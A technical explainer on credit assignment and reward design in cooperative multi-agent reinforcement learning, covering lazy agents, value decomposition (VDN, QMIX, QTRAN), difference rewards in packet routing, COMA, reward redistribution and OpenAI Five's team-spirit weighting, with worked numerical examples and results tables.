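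Checkers shows why a designer might want a team reward. If the second agent eats an apple that its partner would have eaten, it earns 1, but the team's total reward falls by 9 and the mean by 4.5. By the rule of Durugkar and colleagues, the second agent stops gaining from eating the apple once τ exceeds 1/(1 + 4.5) = 0.18. Sunehag and colleagues trained every agent at τ = 1, so their results don't show whether a lower τ would have worked better.

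There were seven tasks, including three maps each for Switch and Fetch. Sunehag and colleagues trained nine network designs ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes. The designs fall into four groups.

| Set-up | How it learns from the team reward | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Each agent fits its own values to the whole reward | Poor |
| Centralised learner | One network chooses both agents' actions | Poor |
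| Centralised learner with value decomposition | One network sees everything but gives each agent a separate value | Intermediate |
| Separate agents with value decomposition | Each agent has its own value, and the sum is fitted to the reward | Best |

### How an agent becomes lazy

Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy agent with a football example from Matthew Hausknecht's doctoral thesis. Two players get the same reward whenever their team scores, and one has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team scores less often than when he leaves the shot to his partner, so he learns not to shoot and never improves because he gets no practice.

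The same thing can happen in a game like Fetch. Suppose that one agent has learned to make 10 round trips per episode, worth 80 points, while its partner stands still. When the partner tries to help, it completes one trip, worth 8 points, but gets in the way so often that the first agent completes only 7. The total falls from 80 to 64, and the partner learns to stand still. If it had learned to pass the first agent without blocking it, they might have made 9 trips each and earned 144. The partner stands still because it failed to learn the task, not because the incentives favor free-riding, since competent work would raise its own reward.

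A lower team weight τ would have kept the partner practising. Its clumsy attempt raises its own reward by 8 and lowers the mean reward by 8, so the attempt increases its blended reward whenever τ is below 0.5.

Using one network to control both agents doesn't solve the problem. Sunehag and colleagues found that the centralised learner also settled on policies in which only one agent was active, because the second agent's exploration disrupted the first agent's good performance. A centralised learner also has to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions. With eight actions per agent, there are 64 combinations for two agents and 32,768 for five.

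Value decomposition did not always prevent laziness either. In Fetch with a single corridor, one of the two agents became lazy when each had its own network. This did not happen when the agents shared weights, presumably because each could then use what the other had learned.

However, identical agents can find it hard to take different roles, such as waiting and going first in a corridor. Sunehag and colleagues therefore also gave each agent a label as part of its input, which improved results in Switch. Agents with shared weights and labels learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly. In Checkers, shared weights caused trouble because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

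### Rewards for events an agent did not cause

An independent learner also faces what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious reward. If an agent in Fetch turns left just as its partner, out of sight, drops off an item, the agent receives 5 points and raises its estimate of the value of turning left. Such coincidences would average out over many trials if the partner always behaved in the same way, but the partner is learning too. As the partner gets better, whatever the agent is trying at the time appears to improve.

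Spurious reward can make a useless action look good to an agent, whereas a lazy agent stops trying because it has correctly learned that its current attempts do harm. Later work sometimes merges the two problems. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) train simulated cars to provoke mistakes by a self-driving car, and they use "laziness" to describe a badly behaved agent earning reward through the good behaviour of others.

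Spurious reward is a bigger problem in larger teams. Suppose each of n agents adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the team's total, and one agent is choosing between two actions, the better of which adds 0.5 more on average. The variances of independent amounts add, so the total has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. If the agent tries each action m times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2n/m). The gap of 0.5 is twice this standard error when m is 32n.

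| Agents n | Standard deviation of the shared reward | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 160 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 320 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1,600 |

The number of trials grows in proportion to n, as it did in the earlier estimate for a shared mean.

In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about methods that adjust policies directly. They treat the teammates' contributions as noise in each agent's update and conclude that its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This growth rate depends on the contributions being independent, but agents in a battle tend to win and lose together. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.2, the variance for ten agents is 28 times that of a single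 contribution, instead of 10 times.

### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues built their method on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return to expect from taking an action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. These estimates are called Q-values. Value decomposition assumes that the team's Q-value is approximately a sum with one term per agent:

Q_team = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n).

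Here h_i is agent i's history of observations and actions, and a_i is the action it takes.

1. Each agent's network computes a value for each of its possible actions from its own history.
2. The training program adds up the values of the actions that the agents took. It compares this sum with a target, which is the team reward just received plus γ times the highest sum available at the next step.
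3. The program adjusts all the networks together to bring the sum closer to the target.
4. When the agents act, each picks the action with the highest value in its own term. These choices also maximise the sum, because an agent's action affects only its own term.

The networks receive no label showing which agent earned a reward, but they can often learn this from each agent's observations. Suppose agent 1 sometimes drops off an item for 5 points while agent 2 waits in a corner where nothing changes. For simplicity, assume that later rewards are ignored, all values start at 0, and each update moves both agents' values by a tenth of the error. After the first drop-off, the sum is 5 too low, so both values rise to 0.5. Next, agent 1 drops off nothing. Its value for that situation is 0 and agent 2's is still 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 too high and both values fall by 0.05.

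After many repetitions, agent 1's value for dropping off an item is 5 higher than for not doing so. The values of all the actions agent 2 tries in its corner settle at the same constant, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. This is correct, because none of them affected the reward. In Fetch, Sunehag and colleagues saw the values separate this way, with each agent's value rising shortly before its own deliveries.

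The sum also reduces the noise. Once agent 1's value predicts its deliveries, those deliveries no longer cause errors that disturb agent 2's value. In the team of five from the table above, if four agents' terms predict 90% of the variance in their contributions, the remaining variance is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 instead of 5. The fifth agent then needs about 45 trials of each action instead of 160.

### Where a sum picks the wrong action

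A sum cannot represent an action being worth more when a partner also takes it. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequences in a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. The first table gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do next, and the second gives the rewards below.

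| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The agents should choose the second table and both play B. If all four action pairs occur equally often, the best additive fit values each pair at the average reward for agent 1's action plus the average for agent 2's action, minus the average for the whole table. In the second table, these averages are 0.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 2.5 overall, so the fitted value of two Bs is 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. This is less than the 7 available from the first table, so agent 1 chooses the wrong table. When Rashid and colleagues trained networks on this game with the additive method, the learned value of two Bs was 6.51 and the agents received 7.

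QMIX, the paper's own method, replaces the sum with a more flexible function of the agents' values. The function must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, so each agent can still choose the action it values most. In the table above, each agent could value A at 0 and B at 1, and the function could turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. QMIX learned the correct payoffs and earned 8.

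QMIX's mixing function is a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. A second network sets these weights from the full state of the game, so the mixture can change with the situation. The agents don't need either network after training. On 14 battle scenarios in the video game StarCraft II, QMIX had the highest win rate overall, ahead of the additive method and independent learners.

A monotonic function still requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. The following game breaks this requirement.

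| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is the best reply only if the other agent also picks action 1, and otherwise it is the worst. An additive fit gives it an average of −5.33, compared with −4 for each of the other actions, so both agents avoid it and earn 0. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) shows that QMIX can also pick a wrong pair of actions in this game and value the best pair at −12 instead of 8. Once agents avoid action 1, they rarely receive the reward of 8, so the mistake is hard to correct.

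Failures of this kind are common in random games. *QTRAN* (2019) reports results for 310 games with three actions per agent and random payoffs. In more than half of the games that a monotonic function could not represent, both the additive method and QMIX missed the best pair of actions. The two methods gave different results in only 19 games; QMIX did better in 14 and the additive method in 5.

The QTRAN method, which learns an unrestricted team value alongside the agents' own values, found the best pair in all 310 games. But Rashid and colleagues found that it barely beat independent learners on relatively easy StarCraft scenarios, so a method that can represent the right answer may still fail to learn it in a large game. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) instead removes the restriction from the mixing network. This recovered the correct payoffs in two small games where QMIX failed, but the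 agents' own best choices no longer automatically form the team's best choice.

### The case for a pure team reward

All these errors are in the estimate of the team's value. The reward still measures exactly what the designer wants, which is a good argument for keeping τ at 1 and leaving credit assignment to the algorithm. A better mixing function or more exploration may later correct a wrong pair of actions, but better learning makes matters worse if the reward is wrong. In Checkers with τ = 0.1, for example, a perfect learner in the second role would take apples from its partner because its reward favours doing so.

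A correct objective is of limited use, however, if the agents don't learn to achieve it in the time available. Willis and colleagues got their best results in Commons Harvest and Clean Up with team weights below 1, but their agents did not use value decomposition to assign credit. Value decomposition also needs a training program that can combine every agent's values. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but may be impractical when the agents have different owners.

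### Shared critics and redistributed rewards

Shared-critic methods also keep the team reward. During training, a network called the critic takes the full state as input and estimates the team's expected return. If the team does better than this estimate, the agents become more likely to repeat what they did. MAPPO, one of the most widely used of these methods, removes the noise in the updates that comes from being in a good or bad situation. It does not separate one agent's contribution from another's, which Kapoor and colleagues identify as a source of noisy updates. Counterfactual methods address this problem by comparing an agent's action with alternatives while holding its teammates' actions fixed.

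Another approach replaces the team reward with separate rewards for each agent and each step. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, do this for games in which the team receives a single reward R at the end. A trained network gives each step a share of R and then gives each agent a share of that step's reward:

r_{i,t} = (agent i's share at step t) × (step t's share) × R.

If R is 20, a step's share is 0.1, and an agent's share of that step is 0.6, the agent receives 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2 for that step. The steps' shares add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares of each step, so the individual rewards add up to 20. During training, the network learns to predict the final reward as a sum of such parts, using what each agent saw and did and how the game ended.

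Kapoor and colleagues claim that adding these rewards to the original team reward is potential-based shaping and leaves the best policies unchanged, which seems too strong. Such shaping preserves the best policies because the extra rewards add up to the same amount whatever the agents do, but an agent's redistributed rewards add up to its share of R, which depends on how the agents played. Suppose one way of playing earns the team 10 and gives an agent a 60% share, and another earns 11 and gives it 40%. Including the original reward, the agent gets 10 + 6 = 16 from the first and 11 + 4.4 = 15.4 from the second, so it prefers the one that is worse for the team.

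The method may work well even if the proof does not hold. In three football tasks and three battle scenarios, agents trained with TAR² earned more reward than agents trained with an equal split of the final reward or with two earlier redistribution methods. In the football tasks, TAR² also matched or beat hand-designed per-step rewards. In the 2024 experiments, on a battle of five marines against six, the hand-designed rewards did better. Every method in the 2025 comparison used MAPPO, so the comparison does not show how redistribution compares with QMIX or other value decomposition methods.

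### Which methods do better now

In 2017, value decomposition clearly beat independent learners and a simple centralised network, but in more recent benchmarks the ranking of methods depends on the task. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods on tasks without an opposing team, such as moving shelves in a warehouse and cooking in a cramped kitchen. Many of the methods that had done best in StarCraft and simulated football fell behind standard ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted their methods too closely to those two games, which reward skills such as surviving enemy attacks more than exploring together or acting at the same moment.

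*Unreal-MAP* (2025) finds a clear advantage for value decomposition when the team reward is sparse, meaning the agents rarely receive any reward, but not on its other tasks. MAPPO did better than the other shared-critic methods in tasks with many agents. A shared critic can also help when the agents' interests partly conflict. In the board game of *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and earned higher returns in the long run.

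## Routing network traffic: global, local, difference and mixed rewards

Value decomposition keeps the team reward, and the learning algorithm must estimate each agent's contribution. If the designer can calculate what the team would have scored without a given agent, a more direct method is to subtract that score from the actual one and train the agent on the difference. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea at NASA in the late 1990s, and one of their first test problems was sending data through a network. Each router picks the next link for its packets, and packets on the same link slow each other down, so the quickest route for one router's traffic may delay the others' traffic by more time than it saves.

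### The difference reward

Suppose three routers each have one packet to send. Routers 1 and 2 can each use either a private link, which takes 7 milliseconds, or a link they share, which takes 3 milliseconds if only one of them uses it and 6 milliseconds per packet if both do. Router 3 is in another part of the network, where its packet takes 5 or 25 milliseconds depending on its route. The team's score is minus the total delay. The table gives the delays in milliseconds when router 2 uses the shared link.

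| Router 1's link | Router 3's delay | Router 1's own delay | Total delay | Total without router 1's packet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | 6 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Private | 5 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Shared | 25 | 6 | 37 | 28 | 9 |
| Private | 25 | 7 | 35 | 28 | 7 |

If router 1's choice is based only on its own delay, it chooses the shared link, which cuts its delay by 1 millisecond but adds 3 milliseconds to router 2's. The last column includes both effects. On the shared link, router 1 is responsible for 9 milliseconds of delay, 6 for its own packet and 3 for the extra wait it causes router 2.

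The difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had if one agent's action were replaced by a fixed default. If G is the team's score, a_i is agent i's action, a_−i stands for everyone else's actions and c_i is the default, then

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i).

In the example, the default is to send nothing. To see that this reward is aligned with the team's score, suppose agent i switches from a_i to b_i while the others carry on as before. Its reward changes by

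[G(b_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)] − [G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)] = G(b_i, a_−i) − G(a_i, a_−i).

The subtracted term contains the default instead of the agent's action, so it doesn't change when the agent switches actions. Any switch that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount, whatever the default is.

Difference rewards therefore have the same Nash equilibria as a full team reward (τ = 1), including the bad ones. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who are both hunting hares still have no reason to switch.

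The proof covers a single decision. If router 1's packet lengthens a queue and router 2 responds a second later by taking another link, router 2's choice depends on router 1's action. So does the subtracted term, and the cancellation fails. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, solve this by resetting everything the agent's action affects, including the later states of other agents. They prove that the reward is then aligned however the system behaves over time. The reset situation need not be one that could have occurred, so the designer needs a record of events and a formula for the score, but no model of how the network would have developed without the agent.

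### Alignment and noise

The team reward is also aligned, so the case for the difference reward depends on how easily an agent can learn from it. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward factored if, when only one agent changes its action, that agent's reward rises exactly when the team's score does. Later work treats factoredness as a matter of degree. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures it by how often an agent's reward and the team's score move in the same direction when that agent changes its action. Learnability is how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own action relative to the actions of others.

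We can calculate both for router 1 if each of the other routers chooses between its two options at random. The "spread" below is the standard deviation of router 1's reward when its own choice is fixed and the others vary, averaged over its two choices. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) calls the square of this spread opacity. Dividing the typical effect of router 1's own switch by the spread gives a simple measure of learnability.

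| Reward | Agrees with team score | Effect of router 1's switch | Spread due to others | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (own delay) | 2 of 4 cases | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Team (total delay) | 4 of 4 cases | 3 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 4 of 4 cases | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The local reward is easy to learn from but wrong whenever router 2 is on the shared link. The routers' own delays add up to the total delay, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, a router can reduce its own delay while increasing the total. The team reward is right in every case, but router 3's delays dominate it. The difference reward is also right in every case, and it removes router 3's delays completely.

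If router 2 stays on the shared link, router 1 needs about 200 trials of each link to tell the links apart with the team reward, but only one trial of each with the difference reward. The figure of 200 comes from the same calculation as for Fetch-like teams in the previous section.

A blend does worse here than either reward alone. Under the rule of Durugkar and colleagues, router 1 prefers the private link once τ exceeds 0.6. But at τ = 0.8 it needs about 510 trials of each link, because its own delay favours one link, the team's delay favours the other, and the two effects partly cancel. The earlier estimate that a lower τ speeds up learning doesn't hold in this case, because helping the team increases the router's own delay.

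*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a group usually can't have rewards that are all factored and all independent of what other agents do. In the routing example, whether router 1 should use the shared link depends on what router 2 is doing, so an aligned reward for router 1 has to vary with router 2's choice.

### Early results in routing

*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* (Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, 1999) tested the difference reward on two small networks under light, medium and heavy traffic. It compared the reward with shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its traffic along the route that is quickest for that traffic. When both methods had full knowledge of recent loads, the difference reward cut the average delay by 8.5% to 15%. Routers that saw only local traffic and had to learn the effects of their choices still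 had delays 2% to 6% shorter than fully informed shortest-path routing.

The routers received their rewards without a central computer. Each packet carried a running sum of the extra delay at every router it passed, and its destination sent the sums back to the routers that had handled the traffic. The default in these experiments removed all traffic to the same destination, so the routers serving that destination shared one difference reward.

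Wolpert and Tumer later studied Braess' paradox, in which a new link makes everyone slower. Six drivers travel between two towns on two routes. Each route has one road with a delay of 10 per driver using it and another with a delay of 50 plus 1 per driver. With three drivers on each route, everyone's delay is 30 + 53 = 83. A fast connecting road is then added, which lets drivers use both of the roads that are quick when empty. In the new equilibrium, two drivers take the shortcut and two take each old route. Four drivers therefore use each of the quick roads, everyone's delay rises to 92, and no driver can reduce it by going back to an old route alone.

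In a simulated network of this shape, with a load of three at each time step, the extra link raised the average cost per packet from 66.50 to 73.00 under shortest-path routing but lowered it from 66.65 to 64.45 with the difference reward. Across the four networks Wolpert and Tumer tested, costs under shortest-path routing were up to 32% higher than with the difference reward, and the paradox rarely occurred with the learning routers.

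The learners had help in both studies. In the 1999 study, each router chose at random between its own learned route and the route from the fully informed shortest-path method. In the later study, about half the routing decisions came from a version of the difference-reward method that had access to every load. Without this help, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network above and worse on a larger one. Both studies compared the difference reward with self-interested routing, not with a team reward, so they support the claim about alignment better than the claim about noise.

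### Computing what would have happened

A difference reward requires computing or estimating the counterfactual score, which is the score with the agent's action replaced by the default. This is easy for a network with known delay formulas, because each router can calculate its own part of the sum. If the score comes from a simulator, the designer has to rerun the simulator for each agent, so a team of fifty needs 51 evaluations where a team reward needs one. In a real city or against a live opponent, nobody can replay the same moment with one action changed.

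Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced this problem in StarCraft battles, which they could not replay exactly. They also point out that it is often unclear what the default should be. Their method, COMA, leaves the team reward as it is and moves the subtraction into the learning algorithm:

1. During training, a shared critic learns to estimate Q(s, u), the team's expected return after joint action u in state s.
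2. For each agent, the critic estimates this return for every action the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions fixed.
3. The program averages these estimates, weighting each action by the probability that the agent's current policy gives it.
4. It subtracts the average from the estimate for the action that the agent took. If the result is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

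Suppose the critic has learned the delays in the three-router example, and router 1 chooses each link half the time. When router 3's delay is 5, the estimates are −17 for the shared link and −15 for the private one. Subtracting their average, −16, gives −1 for the shared link and +1 for the private one. When router 3's delay is 25, the estimates are −37 and −35, which again give −1 and +1. Router 3's delay doesn't affect the results, as with the difference reward, but here nobody has to choose a default.

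The subtraction doesn't change what the agents learn on average. The subtracted amount is the same for all of an agent's actions, and the probabilities of those actions always add up to 1, so its effects cancel out. Foerster and colleagues use this to show that COMA follows the same expected gradient as an ordinary learner trained on the team reward, with less noise. Their critic takes the other agents' actions as input and gives one output for each of the agent's own actions, so with five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

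The table gives average win rates, in percent, in four battles. All three methods train on the same team reward. The method in the middle column has the same kind of critic but subtracts a general estimate of the team's prospects instead of a separate baseline for each agent. For the independent learners, the table gives the better of two versions.

| Battle | Independent learners | Central critic, common baseline | COMA |
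|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest win rate in every battle, 4 to 10 percentage points above the common baseline, though the gap for three marines is within the margin of error. These teams are small, and Foerster and colleagues expected larger teams to be harder because central critics are harder to train and the agents have to coordinate their exploration.

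COMA depends on its critic being accurate about actions the agents did not take, which the critic may rarely have seen. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid a critic in teams whose members act one after another. They use a single regression on past games to fit the team reward as a sum of contributions from each agent's action, then sample how later agents would have responded to a different action. In a test with sixteen agents where they knew the correct credit, their method's mean squared error was one thirtieth of that from giving every agent the team reward. Because a plain sum has the same weakness here as in value decomposition, they also tested a version with terms for pairs of agents.

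Difference rewards also remain in use in their original form. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) extends them to teams with several goals. The method replaces one agent's path with a default and measures how much worse the team's set of possible trade-offs between goals becomes. It improved performance by up to 20% on a task in which robots explore an area and must observe the most valuable targets together.

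### Seven rewards for the same network

*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) examines whether simpler rewards are enough. The agents are routers that split incoming traffic among several paths. The goal is to keep the utilisation of the busiest link (its traffic divided by its capacity) as low as possible, so that the network can absorb sudden bursts.

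All seven rewards use the same formula, 1 minus the utilisation of the busiest link, applied to different sets of links:

- The global reward covers every link in the network.
- The direct local reward covers only the links attached to the router.
- The wider local reward (Mao and colleagues call it "basin") covers every link that the router's traffic can reach.
- Two mixed rewards add the global reward to the direct or the wider local reward, with equal weights.
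- Two adaptive rewards do the same, but the weight on the local part shrinks during training.

The mixed rewards give the global reward a team weight of τ = 0.5, but the global reward is not a mean of the routers' rewards. If every link is within some router's reach, the global reward equals the lowest of the routers' wider local rewards, so the objective is egalitarian rather than utilitarian.

Router e in the simplest network shows how the local rewards differ. It has links to c, d and f, and traffic sent to f continues to c or d. Suppose the links from e to c, d and f have utilisations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the link from f to c is at 0.9, and no other link is above 0.7. The direct local reward is 0.4, while the wider local reward and the global reward are both 0.1. If router e moves some traffic from its link to d onto its link to f, the utilisations of its three links become 0.5, 0.55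 and 0.45, and the link from f to c rises to 0.95. The direct local reward rises to 0.45 although the busiest link has become busier. Mao and colleagues saw this problem in training, where the busiest or the least busy link was one of the two beyond f in most of the runs that failed with the direct local reward.

The wider local reward does not have this fault. A router can change the traffic only on links within its reach, so if the busiest of those becomes less busy, the busiest link in the whole network can't become busier (leaving aside delayed effects). This reward is also more informative than the global one. If the busiest link in the network is a distant one at 0.98, router e can't change the global reward by relieving its own links. A difference reward based on the same score wouldn't help either, because the busiest link would be at 0.98 with or without e's traffic. But the wider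 local reward rises as soon as e relieves the link from f to c.

Mao and colleagues trained agents ten times with each reward on each of three networks. The table shows the percentage of runs that converged, followed by the average utilisation of the busiest link.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30%, 0.767 | 30%, 0.733 | 10%, 0.800 |
| Direct local | 50%, 0.800 | 40%, 0.725 | 30%, 0.750 |
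| Wider local | 50%, 0.740 | 50%, 0.620 | 20%, 0.700 |
| Global + direct local | 60%, 0.767 | 50%, 0.640 | 50%, 0.720 |
| Global + wider local | 80%, 0.750 | 90%, 0.678 | 30%, 0.733 |
| Global + shrinking direct local | 70%, 0.700 | 70%, 0.671 | 60%, 0.733 |
| Global + shrinking wider local | 90%, 0.729 | 90%, 0.725 | 50%, 0.650 |

They conclude that global and local rewards both tend to produce poor policies, that mixed rewards do better without further adjustment, and that adaptive rewards do best with careful setup.

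The table supports them on convergence. Over all three networks, 7 of 30 runs converged with the global reward, 12 of 30 with each local reward, 16 and 20 with the mixed rewards, and 20 and 23 with the adaptive ones. Comparisons on a single network are less certain because each reward had only ten runs there. On the moderate network, nine runs converged with the wider mixed reward and three with the global reward, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02 in Fisher's exact test). Five runs converged with the wider local reward, and the difference between that and the mixed reward's nine could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

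The wider local reward, which has no global part, did best on the goal itself. It gave the lowest utilisation on the moderate network, 0.62, and the lowest average over the three networks, 0.69, compared with 0.70 for both adaptive rewards and 0.77 for the global reward. These results are not evidence that selfish routers do well, because this reward never conflicts with the goal when a router acts alone. The direct local reward, which can conflict with the goal, averaged 0.76.

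The utilisation figures probably leave out the failed runs. Of the 21 averages, 17 match the mean of one value per converged run, with each value rounded to one decimal place. For example, 0.733 is 2.2/3 and 0.678 is 6.1/9. If failed runs are left out, the 0.62 is an average over only the five runs that converged, and an engineer who can train only once may prefer the blend with a 90% chance of converging and a utilisation of 0.678. One who can train ten times and keep the best result has more reason to choose the wider local reward.

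### Letting the local part fade

The adaptive rewards are meant to combine quick early learning with the correct final goal. The reward is the global part plus w times the local part, which corresponds to a team weight of τ = 1/(1 + w). As w falls from 1 to 0.25, τ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it reaches 1 when w is zero. OpenAI's Dota 2 system also raised its team weight during training.

The learning algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so the stored rewards become outdated as w decays. Suppose a router received a global reward of 0.3 and a local reward of 0.5 when w was 1. The buffer holds a reward of 0.8 for that step, but the same step would earn only 0.4 once w has fallen to 0.2. A large buffer or a quick decay makes such mismatches worse, while a small buffer and a slow decay make learning slow. Mao and colleagues found the results sensitive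 to both settings and recommend the fixed blend for this reason. Storing the two parts of the reward separately and adding them with the current w would remove the outdated totals, though the agent's objective would still change as w decays.

Their figures don't show a consistent benefit from fading. On the moderate network, the wider blend converged in 90% of runs with or without fading, and fading raised utilisation from 0.678 to 0.725. On the complex network, fading raised the same blend's convergence rate from 30% to 50% but lowered utilisation from 0.733 to 0.65.

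Mao and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. They say that other techniques bring convergence close to 100% on all three networks but give no results for these, so it is unclear how much the choice of reward would still matter with those techniques in use. They also did not test a difference reward, which they class among methods that need more computation.

### Road traffic

Recent papers on road traffic use global, local and mixed rewards. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) gives every speed-limit sign and ramp signal on a stretch of motorway the same reward, to keep them from working against each other. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) trains nine junctions on the sum of their local rewards. *CoordLight* (2026) rewards each junction for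 its own queue, on the grounds that separate agents have difficulty optimising the average delay of all vehicles directly. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi Agent Deep Reinforcement* (2025) blends each junction's local reward with a regional one, using weights that can differ between regions.

A local reward is a natural choice if the goal is an equilibrium. In *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (2025), each agent splits the drivers travelling from one origin to one destination among the available routes. One possible target is a traffic pattern in which no driver could save time by switching routes. Each agent's reward is how much closer its own drivers get to this equilibrium, and the network reaches it exactly when every agent's drivers do.

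*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, varying how far each agent's learning signal reaches in a road network with 196 signalled junctions. Each junction has a local reward based on its queue, delay and throughput. Agents learned well when their learning signal covered only their own junction or extended to junctions one or two steps away, but performance collapsed when it covered the whole network. The test used only three training runs per setting, but a failure is unsurprising at this size. By the earlier rough estimate, an agent needs 196 times as many trials to detect its own improvement in the average of 196 independent rewards. In a street grid, a junction and its immediate neighbours make a group of five, which keeps the noise low and still includes most of the drivers a badly timed traffic light would delay first.

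## Dota 2 and simulated football: individual rewards as temporary help

In Dota 2 and football, designers add individual rewards, such as rewards for collecting gold or completing passes, because wins and goals are too rare for agents to learn quickly from them alone. Some of the training methods below phase out these rewards. Others keep them to the end, which risks producing a team that collects more gold or completes more passes but wins less often.

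### Rewards for a hero and rewards for the team

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. That April, the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, and each copy received an input identifying its hero. Training adjusted each hero's actions according to that hero's own reward, so sharing a network did not give the heroes the same incentives.

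Berner and colleagues gave some rewards to the whole team and others only to the hero concerned. The table shows some of them.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

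The reward for a kill itself is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the deduction keeps the total reward from becoming too high. Each hero's reward also has the enemy team's average reward subtracted from it, so losing a tower lowers a team's reward as much as destroying one raises it.

The team weight τ (OpenAI's "team spirit") does not affect rewards that all heroes receive equally. A win adds 5 to each hero's own reward and to the team mean, so the blend also rises by 5 whatever τ is. Even at τ = 0, the heroes have a common interest in winning and in destroying buildings. Raising τ only makes each hero's reward depend more on the other heroes' gold, injuries and deaths.

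With the first section's weights for a team of five, a death at τ = 0.3 lowers the reward of the hero that dies by 0.76 and each teammate's reward by 0.06. At τ = 0.8, the reductions are 0.36 and 0.16.

These weights also affect whether a hero should leave gold for a teammate. If we count only the reward for the gold itself, a hero at τ = 0.3 should leave it only if the teammate would collect at least 12.7 times as much. The factor falls to 2.25 at τ = 0.8 and to 1 at τ = 1. Leaving gold for the hero who can use it best can also help to win the game, which brings a reward at every τ. Like human teams, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes as it improved, though Berner and colleagues don't attribute this to the team weight.

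Berner and colleagues also used an individual penalty to change how the whole team moved. At one stage, all five heroes tended to move together along one of the map's three lanes, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other two. The researchers then assigned each hero to a random selection of lanes and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent in the wrong one. A later comparison showed that the lane assignments had made little difference.

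The agents can learn without any of these extra rewards, but much more slowly. In a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing, they reached a skill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program that could beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. A team rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

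### Raising the team weight during training

Berner and colleagues wanted the agents to finish training at τ = 1, where every hero acts for the whole team. They started training at τ = 0.3 to reduce the variance of the learning updates while the heroes were still learning to move and fight.

By the rough estimate in the first section, detecting an improvement in a hero's own play takes only about 2.5% more trials at τ = 0.3 than at τ = 0. Most of the noise from teammates' rewards is therefore absent at 0.3, although the rewards that go to every hero are noisy at any τ.

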